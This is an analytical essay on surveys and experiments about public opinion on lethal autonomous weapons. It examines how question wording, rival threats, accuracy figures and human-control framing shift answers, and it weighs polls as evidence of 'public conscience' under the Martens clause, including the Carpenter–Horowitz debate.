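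| Question | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings 2018, no condition | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| Brookings 2018, adversaries already developing them | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Gallup 2025, no condition | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Gallup 2025, other countries develop them first | 53% | 32% | 15% |

Support rose by 15 points in the Brookings survey and 14 in the Gallup survey, although the two were conducted seven years apart with different panels and different descriptions of the technology. In both, the strongest answer grew most. Axios reports that 25% of Gallup respondents chose "strongly support" in the rival scenario, up 13 points, which accounts for nearly all of the increase. In the Brookings survey, "definitely yes" rose from 18% to 29%, while "possibly yes" rose only from 12% to 16%. Opposition fell in both surveys while the share of undecided people hardly changed, so the undecided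 were not the main source of the new support.

The same people seem to have answered both of Gallup's questions, and Vigers and Lall mention no random split. If so, at least a third of the original opponents dropped their opposition within a minute or so, since total opposition fell from 48% to 32%.

The 14-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if Gallup had split its 3,128 respondents into halves and asked each half one question, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 3.5 points. But the same people answered both questions, so the first could have affected answers to the second. It may have prompted some people to reconsider and led others to repeat their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. If the desire to look consistent had the larger effect, the true effect of adding a rival to the scenario is more than 14 points.

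*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) avoids this problem with a randomised experiment on 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people were told that rivals were already developing them, and also when they were told that allies were. The paper concludes that security concerns can override opposition to these weapons. This fits the result for rivals well but the result for allies less well, because an ally's weapons are not much of a threat. Perhaps people took any foreign programme as a sign that the technology was coming anyway, or that respectable countries found it acceptable.

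The same experiment found that competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Respondents apparently saw no conflict between keeping up with other countries and wanting everyone to stop. This helps to reconcile Gallup's 53% with the 74% who wanted a treaty banning the weapons in the survey by the University of Maryland's CISSM, which had found 81% in favour a year earlier. A treaty would bind rivals too, so people who want the US to match other countries' weapons have a reason to support one. If the two samples represent the same public, at least 27% of Americans must hold both views.

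Threats seem to matter outside experiments as well. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr and colleagues find more support for military AI among Europeans who distrust Russia and among people with hawkish views on foreign policy. They expected people who see AI as risky to be less supportive, but found they were more supportive. They suggest that some people may see a dangerous technology as one their own side needs. These findings are correlations, but they are consistent with the experiments.

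### New information or a reminder

For error rates, a 48-point swing more likely means that people are applying a real opinion to the facts in front of them than that they have no real opinion. Without a figure, people guessed that a piloted drone would misidentify its target more than a third of the time and an autonomous one more than half the time. When given figures, most chose the drone that was less likely to kill civilians.

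The design made it easy for participants to rely on the risk figures. These were the only stated difference between the drones apart from who chose the target, and participants may have sensed that the researchers expected them to use the figures. Real decisions also involve cost, reliability, escalation and many other factors. An experiment that described all of these would probably find a smaller effect of accuracy, because fewer respondents would decide on accuracy alone.

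The detail about rivals is different because it was hardly new to respondents. In the same Gallup survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, so most already believed something close to the premise. Mentioning rivals probably worked by bringing that belief to mind, much as Zaller's theory predicts. But it also changed the decision, because a person can consistently oppose their country being the first to build a weapon and still support building it to avoid being the last without it. It would be wrong to quote either figure as the share of Americans who support autonomous weapons.

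The premises also differ in how realistic they are. Other countries are building such weapons, and Jungherr and colleagues describe autonomous drones as an important feature of Ukraine's defence. The accuracy figures are less realistic. They supposedly came from previous operations, but in 2023 Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka themselves wrote that no technology could yet distinguish lawful from unlawful targets as well as human judgment can. Better machines may change that, but the public still wouldn't have one agreed figure. A defence ministry or a manufacturer would publish one, critics would dispute it, and the error rate in open desert would be of little use in predicting the rate in a crowded village.

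A percentage in a vignette is also much less vivid than an accident. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka note that psychologists have found people forgive human errors more readily than errors by machines. Footage of a single attack on a wedding might undo the effect of a reassuring statistic, but none of these experiments showed respondents such footage. No version of the Nigerian scenario made the autonomous drone the less accurate option, either. Only 7% chose it in the control group, so support had little room to fall, but such a version could have shown how firmly the 7% held their view.

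Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka predict that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove better than human-operated ones at telling targets from civilians, and that restrictions may therefore not last. Their data support the narrower prediction that most people would choose the more accurate of two drones if they had to choose one, though they might want neither. When the two drones were equally accurate, respondents preferred the one with a pilot by about six to one, so the authors' prediction also requires the machine to be better than a human pilot, who may well have AI to help by then.

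## What happens when the question mentions human control

When the two drones in the Nigerian scenario were equally accurate, 86% of respondents chose the one with a human pilot. National polls also find majorities for keeping a human in charge, but pollsters word the question differently. Some describe a weapon that acts without humans and ask whether people oppose it. Others ask whether humans should make lethal decisions. A few researchers vary the amount of human control and measure how responses change.

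### Opposing a weapon that acts alone

Ipsos has asked people in more than 20 countries the same question about autonomous weapons three times. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the last two rounds, and the sponsor of a poll usually chooses the questions and has a stake in the answer. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets "without human intervention", and that these were "different than current day 'drones' where humans select and attack targets". Ipsos then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war.

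Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…* (2019) reports that average opposition to the use of fully autonomous weapons rose from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in late 2018. It was still 61% in the third round, which ended in January 2021, with 21% in support and 17% undecided, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes a later survey for another sponsor, which does not extend the series because it covered developing the weapons as well as using them.

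The 61% is a simple average across countries, so Hungary counts as much as India. In 2018 opposition ranged from 37% in India to 78% in Turkey. The change in the list of countries between rounds does not explain the rise. The 2018 average is still 61% without Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, which were not on the 2017 list.

Opinion in some countries also moved more than the average, and in opposite directions. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* puts support in 2017 at 34% in the United States and 47% in China. By the end of 2018, support had fallen to 24% and 32%. Over the same period, opposition in Russia fell from 69% to 59%. The wording was the same both times, so something else changed opinion among the public, or at least among the people on the panels.

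Mentioning drones partly answers Horowitz's objection about people who dislike all weapons, because it tells respondents which feature is at issue. But Ipsos did not ask how they felt about drones with human operators, so nobody can subtract the general dislike of weapons from the 61%. Asking a random half of the sample about ordinary drones would have fixed this. The sentence about the United Nations may also have raised opposition, since people could infer from an official review of moral implications that something is wrong.

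Ipsos then asked opponents to choose their concerns from a list. In 2018, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% said they would be unaccountable, and 45% said they would be subject to technical failures. In the Nigerian experiment, people wrote down their own reasons and mentioned mistakes far more often than responsibility. The questions and samples differed, but a list probably reminds people of objections they would not have thought of themselves.

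### Polls taken during the Anthropic dispute

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, a deadline to widen the military's access to them or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. By early March, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk and Anthropic had sued, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

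Several organisations commissioned polls within days. On 25 February, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,976 American adults about lethal force for ITIF, and 79% said that a human being should always make the final decision. From 6 to 8 March the same firm surveyed 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which came at the subject from several sides:

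| Question, shortened | Answer options | For human control | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should lethal decisions involve "meaningful human judgment"? | Agree/disagree | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Should military policy require an operator's approval before an AI system kills? | Yes/no | 73% | 13% | 15% |
| Do you support requiring an operator's approval before an AI system takes a life? | Support/oppose | 72% | 13% | 15% |
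| Should AI weapons "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life in war? | Agree/disagree | 57% | 29% | 14% |

Rocco's press release leads with the 75% and omits the 57%. A reader would conclude that about one in ten Americans is comfortable letting AI decide, but the last row suggests that nearly three in ten are.

### Why 75% in one question and 57% in another

Acquiescence could account for the whole gap. If the two questions are exact opposites and 18% of respondents agree with whatever they read, then 57% really want a human to decide, 11% would let the weapon decide, and 14% are unsure. Adding the 18% to each side gives 75% agreeing that humans should use their judgment and 29% agreeing that weapons may decide alone, as in the poll. This match is weak evidence for acquiescence, because the same share of people was unsure both times, so some percentage of automatic agreement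 would always have made the sums work.

Support for human control was almost as high in the two questions about an operator's approval, which did not have agree/disagree answers, as in the question that did. The word "agree" is therefore unlikely to have inflated the 75% by much. This is only a partial test, because in both questions the answer in favour of human control was still the positive one ("yes" or "support") and came first, so people who tend to say yes to anything would have chosen it too.

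The word "ever" could also matter, because a person asked whether AI weapons should ever decide alone needs only one acceptable case to say yes. Someone might generally want humans to make lethal decisions but allow an exception for a ship under missile attack. But if many people had such exceptions in mind, they should have rejected the word "always" in the ITIF poll, and 79% accepted it. Perhaps "ever" prompts people to look for exceptions and "always" does not.

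The questions differ in how strict a limit they propose, but that explains little of the gap in support. An officer who picks the area and the type of target has used "meaningful human judgment" even if the weapon then chooses whom to hit, so a person could agree that humans should use their judgment and still let the weapon make the final decision. But requiring an operator's approval before every killing is about as strict as forbidding weapons to decide alone, and support was 72% or 73% for the first and 57% for the second.

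Clumsy wording may partly explain the result. Morning Consult asked "Do you believe AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide…?" but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Because the question ended with "without a human making the final decision", some respondents may have chosen "agree" to say that a human should make it. The share of strong answers also suggests this. 15% "strongly" agreed that AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide alone, while only 5% or 6% took the strongest position against human control in the other three questions. People who would allow only rare exceptions had more reason to choose "somewhat agree".

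Respondents' misreading of the question and their habit of saying yes explain the pattern better than a large hidden group that favours autonomous killing. The 29% is probably too high and the 57% too low, while the 75% may be somewhat too high. Even the least favourable wording produced a majority of about two to one for human control.

### From the principle to the dispute

Democrats and Republicans agreed about who should make lethal decisions and parted ways when the question turned to who should enforce this.

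| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before lethal force (ITIF) | 81% | 81% |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons (ITIF) | 58% | 43% |
| Sides with Anthropic in the dispute (Change Research) | 78% | 14% |

The last row comes from a survey of 1,541 registered voters between 8 and 12 March, so some of the difference may reflect the sample. But no plausible difference between adults and registered voters could explain the whole gap between 43% and 14%. Change Research told respondents that Anthropic's rules limit military uses to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth says AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. According to Change Research's summary, the description mentioned neither autonomous weapons nor human control. It did name Hegseth, a prominent member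 of a Republican administration, and 62% of Republicans sided with him.

Change Research also asked what should happen in general if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. Forty-two percent would let the company decide, 23% wanted a compromise, and 17% would let the military use the technology anyway. When the question named the parties and offered no compromise, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth.

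Neither result measures support for human control, because a voter can want a human to approve every strike and still think that Congress or the Pentagon, not a supplier, should make that rule. One independent in the survey wanted Congress to decide when the government may use AI companies' technology. Another complained that Anthropic could not dictate terms after taking $200 million of public money. Many people had also had little time to form a view. In the ITIF survey, 56% had heard not much or nothing at all about the dispute.

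### Six military uses in nine countries

It is easy to agree with a principle when the question mentions nothing that competes with it. Jungherr and colleagues instead asked people to rate specific uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involved lethal force and three did not, and within each set the AI had a progressively larger role. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each country online between late January and early March 2026.

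| Use of AI | Lethal? | Nine-country average | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find supply routes | No | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | No | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Identifies potential targets for air strikes | Yes | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
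| Suggests attack options during combat | Yes | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

(The averages give each country equal weight. Differences between countries are approximate, because people in different countries may use the scale differently.)

The weapon that acts without human intervention ranked last in all nine countries. The average was about 0.4 points lower for carrying out attacks alone than for suggesting them, but less than 0.1 lower for controlling the jamming drones than for recommending evacuation routes. People seem to object to autonomy mainly in systems used to kill.

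The objection to the autonomous weapon was surprisingly mild, with the average rating falling below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain. Yet the same respondents largely agreed that no machine should decide who lives or dies "without human control", with average agreement ranging from 5.5 out of 7 in China to 6.2 in Germany. Someone who fully accepted that principle and took it literally would have given the weapon a 1, but Americans gave the principle an average of 6.05 and the weapon 4.31.

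Differences in who answered explain some of this. Of the 1,000 Americans, 928 gave a view on the principle but only 779 rated the weapon. Across the nine countries, people with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six uses unrated, mostly by choosing "cannot assess", so the ratings probably overstate support. But missing answers cannot fully reconcile the two results, because the weapon's average would have been about 3.8 even if the 149 Americans who gave a view on the principle but didn't rate the weapon had all given it the lowest possible rating.

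The description of the weapon probably matters more. Jungherr and colleagues called it an AI-controlled "defense system" and described it as destroying "enemy units", not people. They acknowledge that people with moral objections would probably have resisted an offensive weapon more. Respondents may also have assumed that humans had built the system, chosen where to put it and switched it on, which some would count as control.

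The averages also hide considerable disagreement. Americans' ratings of the autonomous weapon averaged 4.31, with a standard deviation of almost 2 points on a scale 6 points wide, the largest for any use. The average therefore does not mean that most Americans were lukewarm.

Moral objections to lethal autonomy only weakly predicted how people rated the autonomous weapon. Jungherr and colleagues found that, among people with otherwise similar views, those whose objections were one standard deviation stronger rated it 0.17 points lower. Those whose belief that AI benefits society was one standard deviation stronger rated it 0.74 points higher. Many people may be judging AI in general when a pollster asks them about an AI weapon, though these correlations cannot establish causation.

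The survey also cannot show how much the phrase "without human intervention" lowers support, because every respondent rated the same six items and nobody saw a version of the defence system in which an operator approved each attack. The items differ in task as well as autonomy, since suggesting an attack differs from destroying a unit. Describing the same system to everyone, but with an operator for a randomly chosen group, would isolate the effect of human control. Jungherr and colleagues call for experiments with different levels of oversight.

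### Experiments that change who is in control

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The researchers varied the level of autonomy between full human control and full machine control. This had little effect on how much people trusted the system to be reliable. But as the machine's autonomy increased, people had less of what the researchers call interpersonal trust, and they blamed the drone's operator less when a mistake killed civilians.

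The result for reliability seems inconsistent with Americans' guesses about the Nigerian scenario, where they expected the autonomous drone to misidentify targets far more often than the piloted one. The difference may have arisen because the people guessing about Nigeria were asked about both drones, whereas respondents in Zwald and colleagues' experiments had no comparison to make if each saw only one level of autonomy, as is usual. Someone who considers a machine fairly reliable may still think a human is more reliable.

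The blame that operators escape may fall on the machine. *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), a news report on research by the psychologist Rael Dawtry and others at the University of Essex, says that people hold a robot more responsible for the same deaths when it is described as more advanced. This result and that of Zwald and colleagues are consistent with blame shifting from the operator to the machine, but only a single experiment measuring blame for both could show that it does. If it does, critics of autonomous weapons have a point about accountability, because a robot cannot be put on trial.

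None of this shows how much people would give up to keep a human in control. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to measure this and registered it in May 2026, before collecting data. They planned to randomly assign 1,500 Americans to read about either weapons or judges, and about AI that acts either alone or with human oversight. Each person would first choose between the AI and the existing human system when both perform equally well. The AI would then improve in steps, from 1% better to 30% better and beyond, until the person switched to it or had refused every offer.

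The step at which someone switches indicates how much they value the human decision. People who refuse at every step and on every measure object unconditionally. To test whether participants will also pay for their views, the researchers set aside $100 for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Participants in the weapons groups can raise or cut the donation, but only by giving up some of a possible bonus.

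Chan and Kurtis define oversight in their experiment as a human who "authorizes or can override each decision". This covers both a human in the loop and a human on the loop, so if oversight raises support, the experiment can't show which arrangement caused the increase. With 375 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 7 percentage points, so the experiment could also miss a modest effect.

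### What "human control" could mean to a respondent

Specialists say a weapon system is under meaningful human control when a person understands what it is doing, can intervene in time and can be held responsible. None of the polls gave respondents this definition. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, point out that even the term "autonomous weapon" can refer to anything from a drone to a robot soldier or a computer virus, and that people imagine the rest when a term is this vague.

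"Human control" can also refer to something other than weapons. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in October 2026 about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That question was not about weapons. Some respondents may have been thinking of powerful models escaping their makers, and others of employers or officials leaving decisions to software. Respondents could also rate a goal as important without giving up another. About as many gave the same rating to protecting workers, and nobody had to choose between the two.

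Some respondents evidently see no conflict between AI control and human control. In the ITIF survey, 81% of Republicans wanted a human to make every final decision about lethal force, and 35% wanted the country to develop and deploy "AI-controlled weapons", so at least 16% of Republicans wanted both. They may imagine an AI that finds and tracks the target while a soldier gives the order.

Combining human and AI judgment is also popular outside the military. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read a medical scan, even if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent wanted a human and AI together, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. The Nigerian experiment didn't offer a combined option, so some people who switched to the more accurate autonomous drone might have preferred a pilot advised by its software. Respondents who want both may hope for the machine's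 accuracy and a human's conscience, or may simply assume that two opinions are better than one.

In practice, the human's role can be minimal. An operator who has a few seconds to approve each target and no way to check the software's reasoning satisfies the requirement that 72% of Americans supported in March. Jungherr and colleagues cite research showing that people who supervise automated systems lose track of what is happening and find it harder to step in. It is unclear from the polls whether the public would accept such an arrangement. An experiment could test this by describing the same weapon to everyone and varying only whether the operator has ten seconds or ten minutes to decide.

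### Whether wanting human control means wanting a ban

A strict requirement for human approval comes close to a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it does not forbid a country to research or build them, and a rule for the US military does not bind anyone else. Respondents seem to distinguish between using these weapons and developing them. In the ITIF survey, 79% wanted humans to make the final decision, but only 13% opposed all research on AI-controlled weapons. Among Republicans, 48% said that the US must develop such weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries, and 34% said that they should be banned. Since 81% of Republicans wanted a human to decide, at least 29% of them wanted both human control and development.

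Governments have likewise separated support for human control from support for restrictions. In October 2019, YouGov surveyed people in ten European countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch, which coordinates the campaign, noted that all ten governments agreed that human control over the use of force is important, but none was working for a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

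Their publics went further when YouGov asked directly about a ban. According to Swissinfo's *Poll: most Swiss support ban on killer robots*, only 13% across the ten countries thought their country should not support one, and 14% did not know or would not say, which leaves about 73% in favour. In the Netherlands, 80% wanted a ban, although only 68% had told Ipsos the year before that they opposed using the weapons. A ban may appeal to some people who are unsure about the weapons, because it would also disarm other countries. But the polls came from different firms, and opponents of the weapons had to answer "yes" to YouGov's question and "oppose" to Ipsos's. Any of these differences could explain the extra 12 points.

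## Polls as evidence of "public conscience" in the laws of war

Campaigners for a ban use such polls as legal evidence as well as political pressure. They rely on the Martens clause, which a Russian delegate, Friedrich Martens, proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899 and which later treaties repeat. Under the clause, international law still protects people in war in situations that no treaty covers, through principles based on long-standing custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The quoted words come from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's preamble has contained almost the same sentence since 1980.

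Human Rights Watch turned the clause against autonomous weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The Martens clause has legal force, so states must respect the dictates of public conscience when no treaty covers a weapon.
2. Public opinion is part of the evidence for what public conscience dictates.
3. Polls show that most people oppose autonomous weapons.
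4. Therefore autonomous weapons offend public conscience, and states should prohibit them.

Lawyers dispute the first two premises. Carpenter and Horowitz argued about the third in 2016.

### Whether the clause can outlaw a weapon

Human Rights Watch (2018) states the first premise cautiously, writing that the clause "creates a legal duty to consider the moral implications of emerging technology". A government could fulfil that duty by considering public conscience and still deploy the weapon. To show that the weapon is already illegal, campaigners need the stronger claim that a weapon is illegal if it offends public conscience.

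The International Court of Justice came close to ruling on that claim in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Russia argued that later treaties had made the clause redundant, and Britain argued that it does not by itself make a weapon illegal. The court rejected the Russian view and wrote that the clause had proved "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". But it did not hold that public conscience outlaws nuclear weapons, and it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Fifty years of protest against nuclear weapons did not secure a prohibition through the clause, so a few polls are unlikely to secure one for autonomous weapons.

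Two well-known articles from 2000 also give the Martens Clause a limited role. Theodor Meron wrote in the *American Journal of International Law* that, except in extreme cases, the clause cannot outlaw a weapon on its own, least of all a contested one. Antonio Cassese argued that Martens had devised it largely to rescue a deadlocked conference, and that its main use today is in interpreting unclear rules.

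Russia now objects on different grounds, contending that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). If so, the clause has no gap to fill. Most governments at the November conference replied that existing laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Both sides have a point, since the law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but no treaty settles whether a machine may choose whom to kill. Campaigners want public conscience to answer that question.

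So the first premise holds only in its weaker form. States have to take public conscience into account, and it can be a good reason to write a new rule, but it probably doesn't show that a rule against autonomous weapons already exists.

### From conscience to opinion polls

Scientific polling began in the 1930s, so the diplomats of 1899 cannot have had surveys in mind, and they did not say how to determine what public conscience dictates. Two later approaches do not involve asking the public. In the nuclear case, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, one of the dissenting judges, relied on UN General Assembly resolutions because he considered them authoritative. A reader who commented on Horowitz's 2016 post suggested looking at what international lawyers write, though he admitted that this is somewhat circular.

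States have also invoked public conscience without relying on polls. In the preamble to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, they stressed "the role of public conscience in furthering the principles of humanity" and cited as evidence the call for a total ban and the work of the Red Cross and campaign groups. They were giving a reason for a new prohibition, which seems to be the easiest use of the clause to defend.

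When governments held their first expert talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, opponents of a ban objected to using public opinion at all. Carpenter, who spoke at a side event, summarised their objections on Good Authority: opinion is fickle, divided and easy to manipulate, and it might come from self-interest or from fears raised by hype. She took no position on how much weight the Martens Clause deserves, but argued that if public conscience does count, researchers can measure it and test whether it rests on the "principles of humanity" or on something less admirable. This answers the charge of hype well but the charge of fickleness less well, because even an accurate poll measures opinion only at the time it is taken.

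Human Rights Watch has a different defence, that polls are only part of the evidence. In a longer 2018 report, *Heed the Call*, it argued that experts have considered the issue in more depth, so their open letters and statements "reflect conscience even better than surveys do". It also counted more than 160 faith leaders and more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize laureates who backed a ban (Human Rights Watch, 2018). But an open letter records only the people who signed it, not how many declined or would have signed an opposing letter, whereas a poll asks both supporters and opponents.

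The appeal to depth is also awkward for campaigners who cite ordinary polls. If people who have thought about an issue are better guides to the public conscience, then a survey that makes respondents think is better evidence than one that asks for their immediate reaction. By that standard, the strongest American result is the University of Maryland's, in which 74% wanted a treaty after reading arguments on both sides. That result helps the campaign, but the same standard makes it hard to dismiss an experiment merely because it gave respondents something to think about.

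Consulting the public can also be justified without the clause. Millar and Moon point out that twentieth-century decisions to build chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons brought soldiers and civilians new kinds of suffering, so they regard decisions about new weapons as a democratic concern. This is a sound argument for treating the public's answers as politically relevant, but it doesn't make them legally binding.

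Whichever argument one prefers, someone has to decide which public counts. Carpenter wrote in 2014 that Americans do not speak for the rest of the world, and both she and Horowitz later called for surveys in more countries. Those surveys now exist, and they found different levels of opposition. Opposition in the 2018 Ipsos survey was lowest in India, and support in the four-country experiment that Peace Research Center Prague summarises was highest in China. India and China have about a third of the world's people, so an average that gives every country equal weight could differ a good deal from the opinion of a typical person. The Martens clause does not specify whether the typical country or the typical person matters.

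### The 2016 exchange

Horowitz found that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. He concluded that it was "too early to argue" that public opposition puts these weapons in violation of the Martens clause. Carpenter accepted his finding but disagreed with his conclusion.

Carpenter's main objection is that "conscience" means what people think is moral, rather than what they think is expedient. Under the laws of war, commanders and politicians are supposed to weigh military necessity against humanitarian concerns, and where the law is unclear, it refers to public conscience. Telling people that a weapon will protect American troops gives them an expedient reason to support it. If they then do, their answers show when they will set a moral view aside, but not that they never had one. In a comment under Horowitz's post, she described his questions as "asking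 people to turn their consciences off" for long enough to answer.

Carpenter drew a comparison with polls on torture. Some Americans approve of torture when pollsters describe a ticking bomb and tell them to assume that torture works. Yet research by Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and their collaborators found that a majority opposed torture throughout the Bush administration, even in scenarios that favoured it. Carpenter took this as an example of a public conscience that persists even when some individuals depart from it.

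She also complained that Horowitz had tested only conditions that favoured the weapons. If she had described them malfunctioning or slaughtering civilians, she wrote, he would have been the first to object. The best evidence of what the public thinks is therefore people's answers to a plain question, followed by their own explanations.

Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure public conscience directly. He wanted to know whether opposition would hold when the context changed. It did not, so he thinks people should be careful about declaring what public attitudes "are".

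Horowitz thinks that nearly all plain questions frame the issue in some way, and that Carpenter's question mixed people's views of autonomy with their views of weapons. He also has doubts about the follow-up question. Many people have no settled opinion to explain, some lack the words or the background knowledge, and moral attitudes are often unconscious, which makes them especially hard to put into words. The reasons people write down may therefore vary from one day to the next.

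He also questioned her definition of conscience, though he deferred to lawyers on the legal questions. Nothing in the Martens clause restricts conscience to beliefs about right and wrong, and even if it did, people can reach a moral conclusion by comparing costs and benefits. Excluding such reasoning would require reading into the clause the view, associated with Immanuel Kant, that an act's likely consequences should not decide whether it is right.

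Horowitz wants strong evidence from anyone who claims to speak for humanity, whether they say the public opposes these weapons or accepts them. Showing that opposition is easily swayed does not show that the public finds the weapons acceptable. His article neither supports nor opposes a ban.

### The reasons people wrote down

Carpenter's best evidence comes from her 2013 survey, in which YouGov asked respondents to explain their answers. She and her team sorted the comments by theme and described the results on Good Authority in 2014.

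Supporters and opponents both wrote about saving lives, but they were concerned about different people. Supporters mostly wanted to protect "our troops" or national security. Few mentioned foreign civilians, and hardly anyone suggested that autonomous weapons might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do, although some specialists defend the weapons on that ground. Among opponents, three of the four most common themes were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. One wrote, "Killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack." Others worried about hackers, malfunctions or a future tyrant who might turn the weapons on Americans. A very small number feared a robot uprising. Some simply expressed disgust ("It's creepy and inhumane"), which the philosopher Peter Asaro calls the "ugh factor".

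These answers are a good reply to the charge that opposition comes from science fiction. They also suggest that supporters and opponents reason differently, which counting each side would not have shown. But they support a weaker claim than Carpenter's conclusion that the public conscience clearly favours caution.

If only moral objections count as conscience, the relevant figure is the share of the public who object on moral grounds, which must be smaller than the 55% who opposed the weapons. Even if nine in ten opponents had given moral reasons, they would have made up just under half of the sample. Carpenter reports that people who were unsure tended to favour precaution, so some of them might be added to that share, but others might have been thinking of malfunctions.

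It is also hard to tell a moral objection from a technical one. "Robots can't understand what they're doing" could mean that killing without understanding is wrong, or that a machine without understanding will hit the wrong people. Better software would address only the second objection. When people in the Nigerian drone experiment explained why they preferred the piloted drone, most wrote about mistakes. Unlike Carpenter's respondents, who judged one kind of weapon, they were comparing two drones, which may have turned their attention to performance.

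An unprompted answer shows what comes to mind, which may leave out things the person would care about. Almost nobody surveyed in 2013 mentioned that a machine might spare civilians. Nine years later, when researchers told Americans that the autonomous drone was less likely to hit civilians by mistake, most chose it. It seems unlikely that the 2013 respondents had considered that argument and rejected it.

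### Which points survive

Carpenter is right that a changed answer doesn't prove that someone lacks a moral view. Horowitz's test is too strict if it requires opinions to stay the same whatever people learn, because many moral views depend on facts. Most people think killing is wrong but make an exception for self-defence, and nobody concludes that they lack a conscience on the matter. It is more useful to ask which facts change people's minds.

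The later evidence goes against Carpenter on this point. Her objection fits the troop-protection scenario, since the laws of war treat an army's own safety mainly as a military advantage. But the biggest swing in any of the experiments, 48 points, came after respondents were told about the risk to civilians, whose protection is a central purpose of humanitarian law. Respondents who changed their choice for that reason were using their consciences, and a survey that withheld the information would not have recorded the change.

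Her preference for plain questions has a related weakness. When a question omits accuracy, people supply their own assumptions, and Americans who were given no figures expected an autonomous drone to make a great many mistakes. Their opposition may be entirely moral and still be directed at a weapon much more error-prone than the one a government proposes to use. A baseline result therefore shows that most people object to autonomous weapons as they imagine them.

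Horowitz's criticism about mixing autonomy with weapons was fair in 2016, but the comparison of two drones has largely answered it. Both drones were weapons, and when the stated risks were equal, most people still chose the one with a human pilot. So they dislike the autonomy itself, though in most cases not enough to accept more civilian deaths.

The word "dictates" seems too strong for a preference that half the public will give up for a modest gain in accuracy. If the experiments reveal any dictate, it is that armies should choose the weapon that kills fewer innocent people. That principle would count against autonomous weapons only while they are less accurate than human-operated ones.

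Carpenter's criticism of one-sided conditions is still partly unanswered. No participants in the Nigerian experiment read that the autonomous drone was more dangerous. Horowitz himself recommended testing moral, humanitarian and military arguments for and against the weapons. Such a study would show whether unfavorable information about the weapons changes opinion as much as favorable information does.

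### Four kinds of reasoning

Horowitz has since worked with the political scientist Sarah Maxey on the question that he and Carpenter left open, namely which opponents would change their minds. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, argue that the stability of someone's attitude depends on two things. One is moral conviction, meaning that the person sees the issue as a matter of right and wrong. The other is whether the person cares about what the weapon inherently is or about what happens when armies use it. Crossing the two gives four kinds of reasoning, which these invented remarks illustrate:

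| | With moral conviction | Without moral conviction |
|---|---|---|
| **Concerned with inherent features** | "A machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is." | "I don't trust software to do something this complicated." |
| **Concerned with outcomes** | "It would be wrong to use them if more civilians died." | "They're worth having if they win battles." |

*Morally Opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) presented an earlier version, which named its four types moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology skeptics. It defined them by morality and effectiveness, a slightly different pair of dimensions from the newer table's, so the names fit that table only roughly. "Moral instinct" seems to belong at the top left and "technology skeptics" at the top right, with the two outcome types below.

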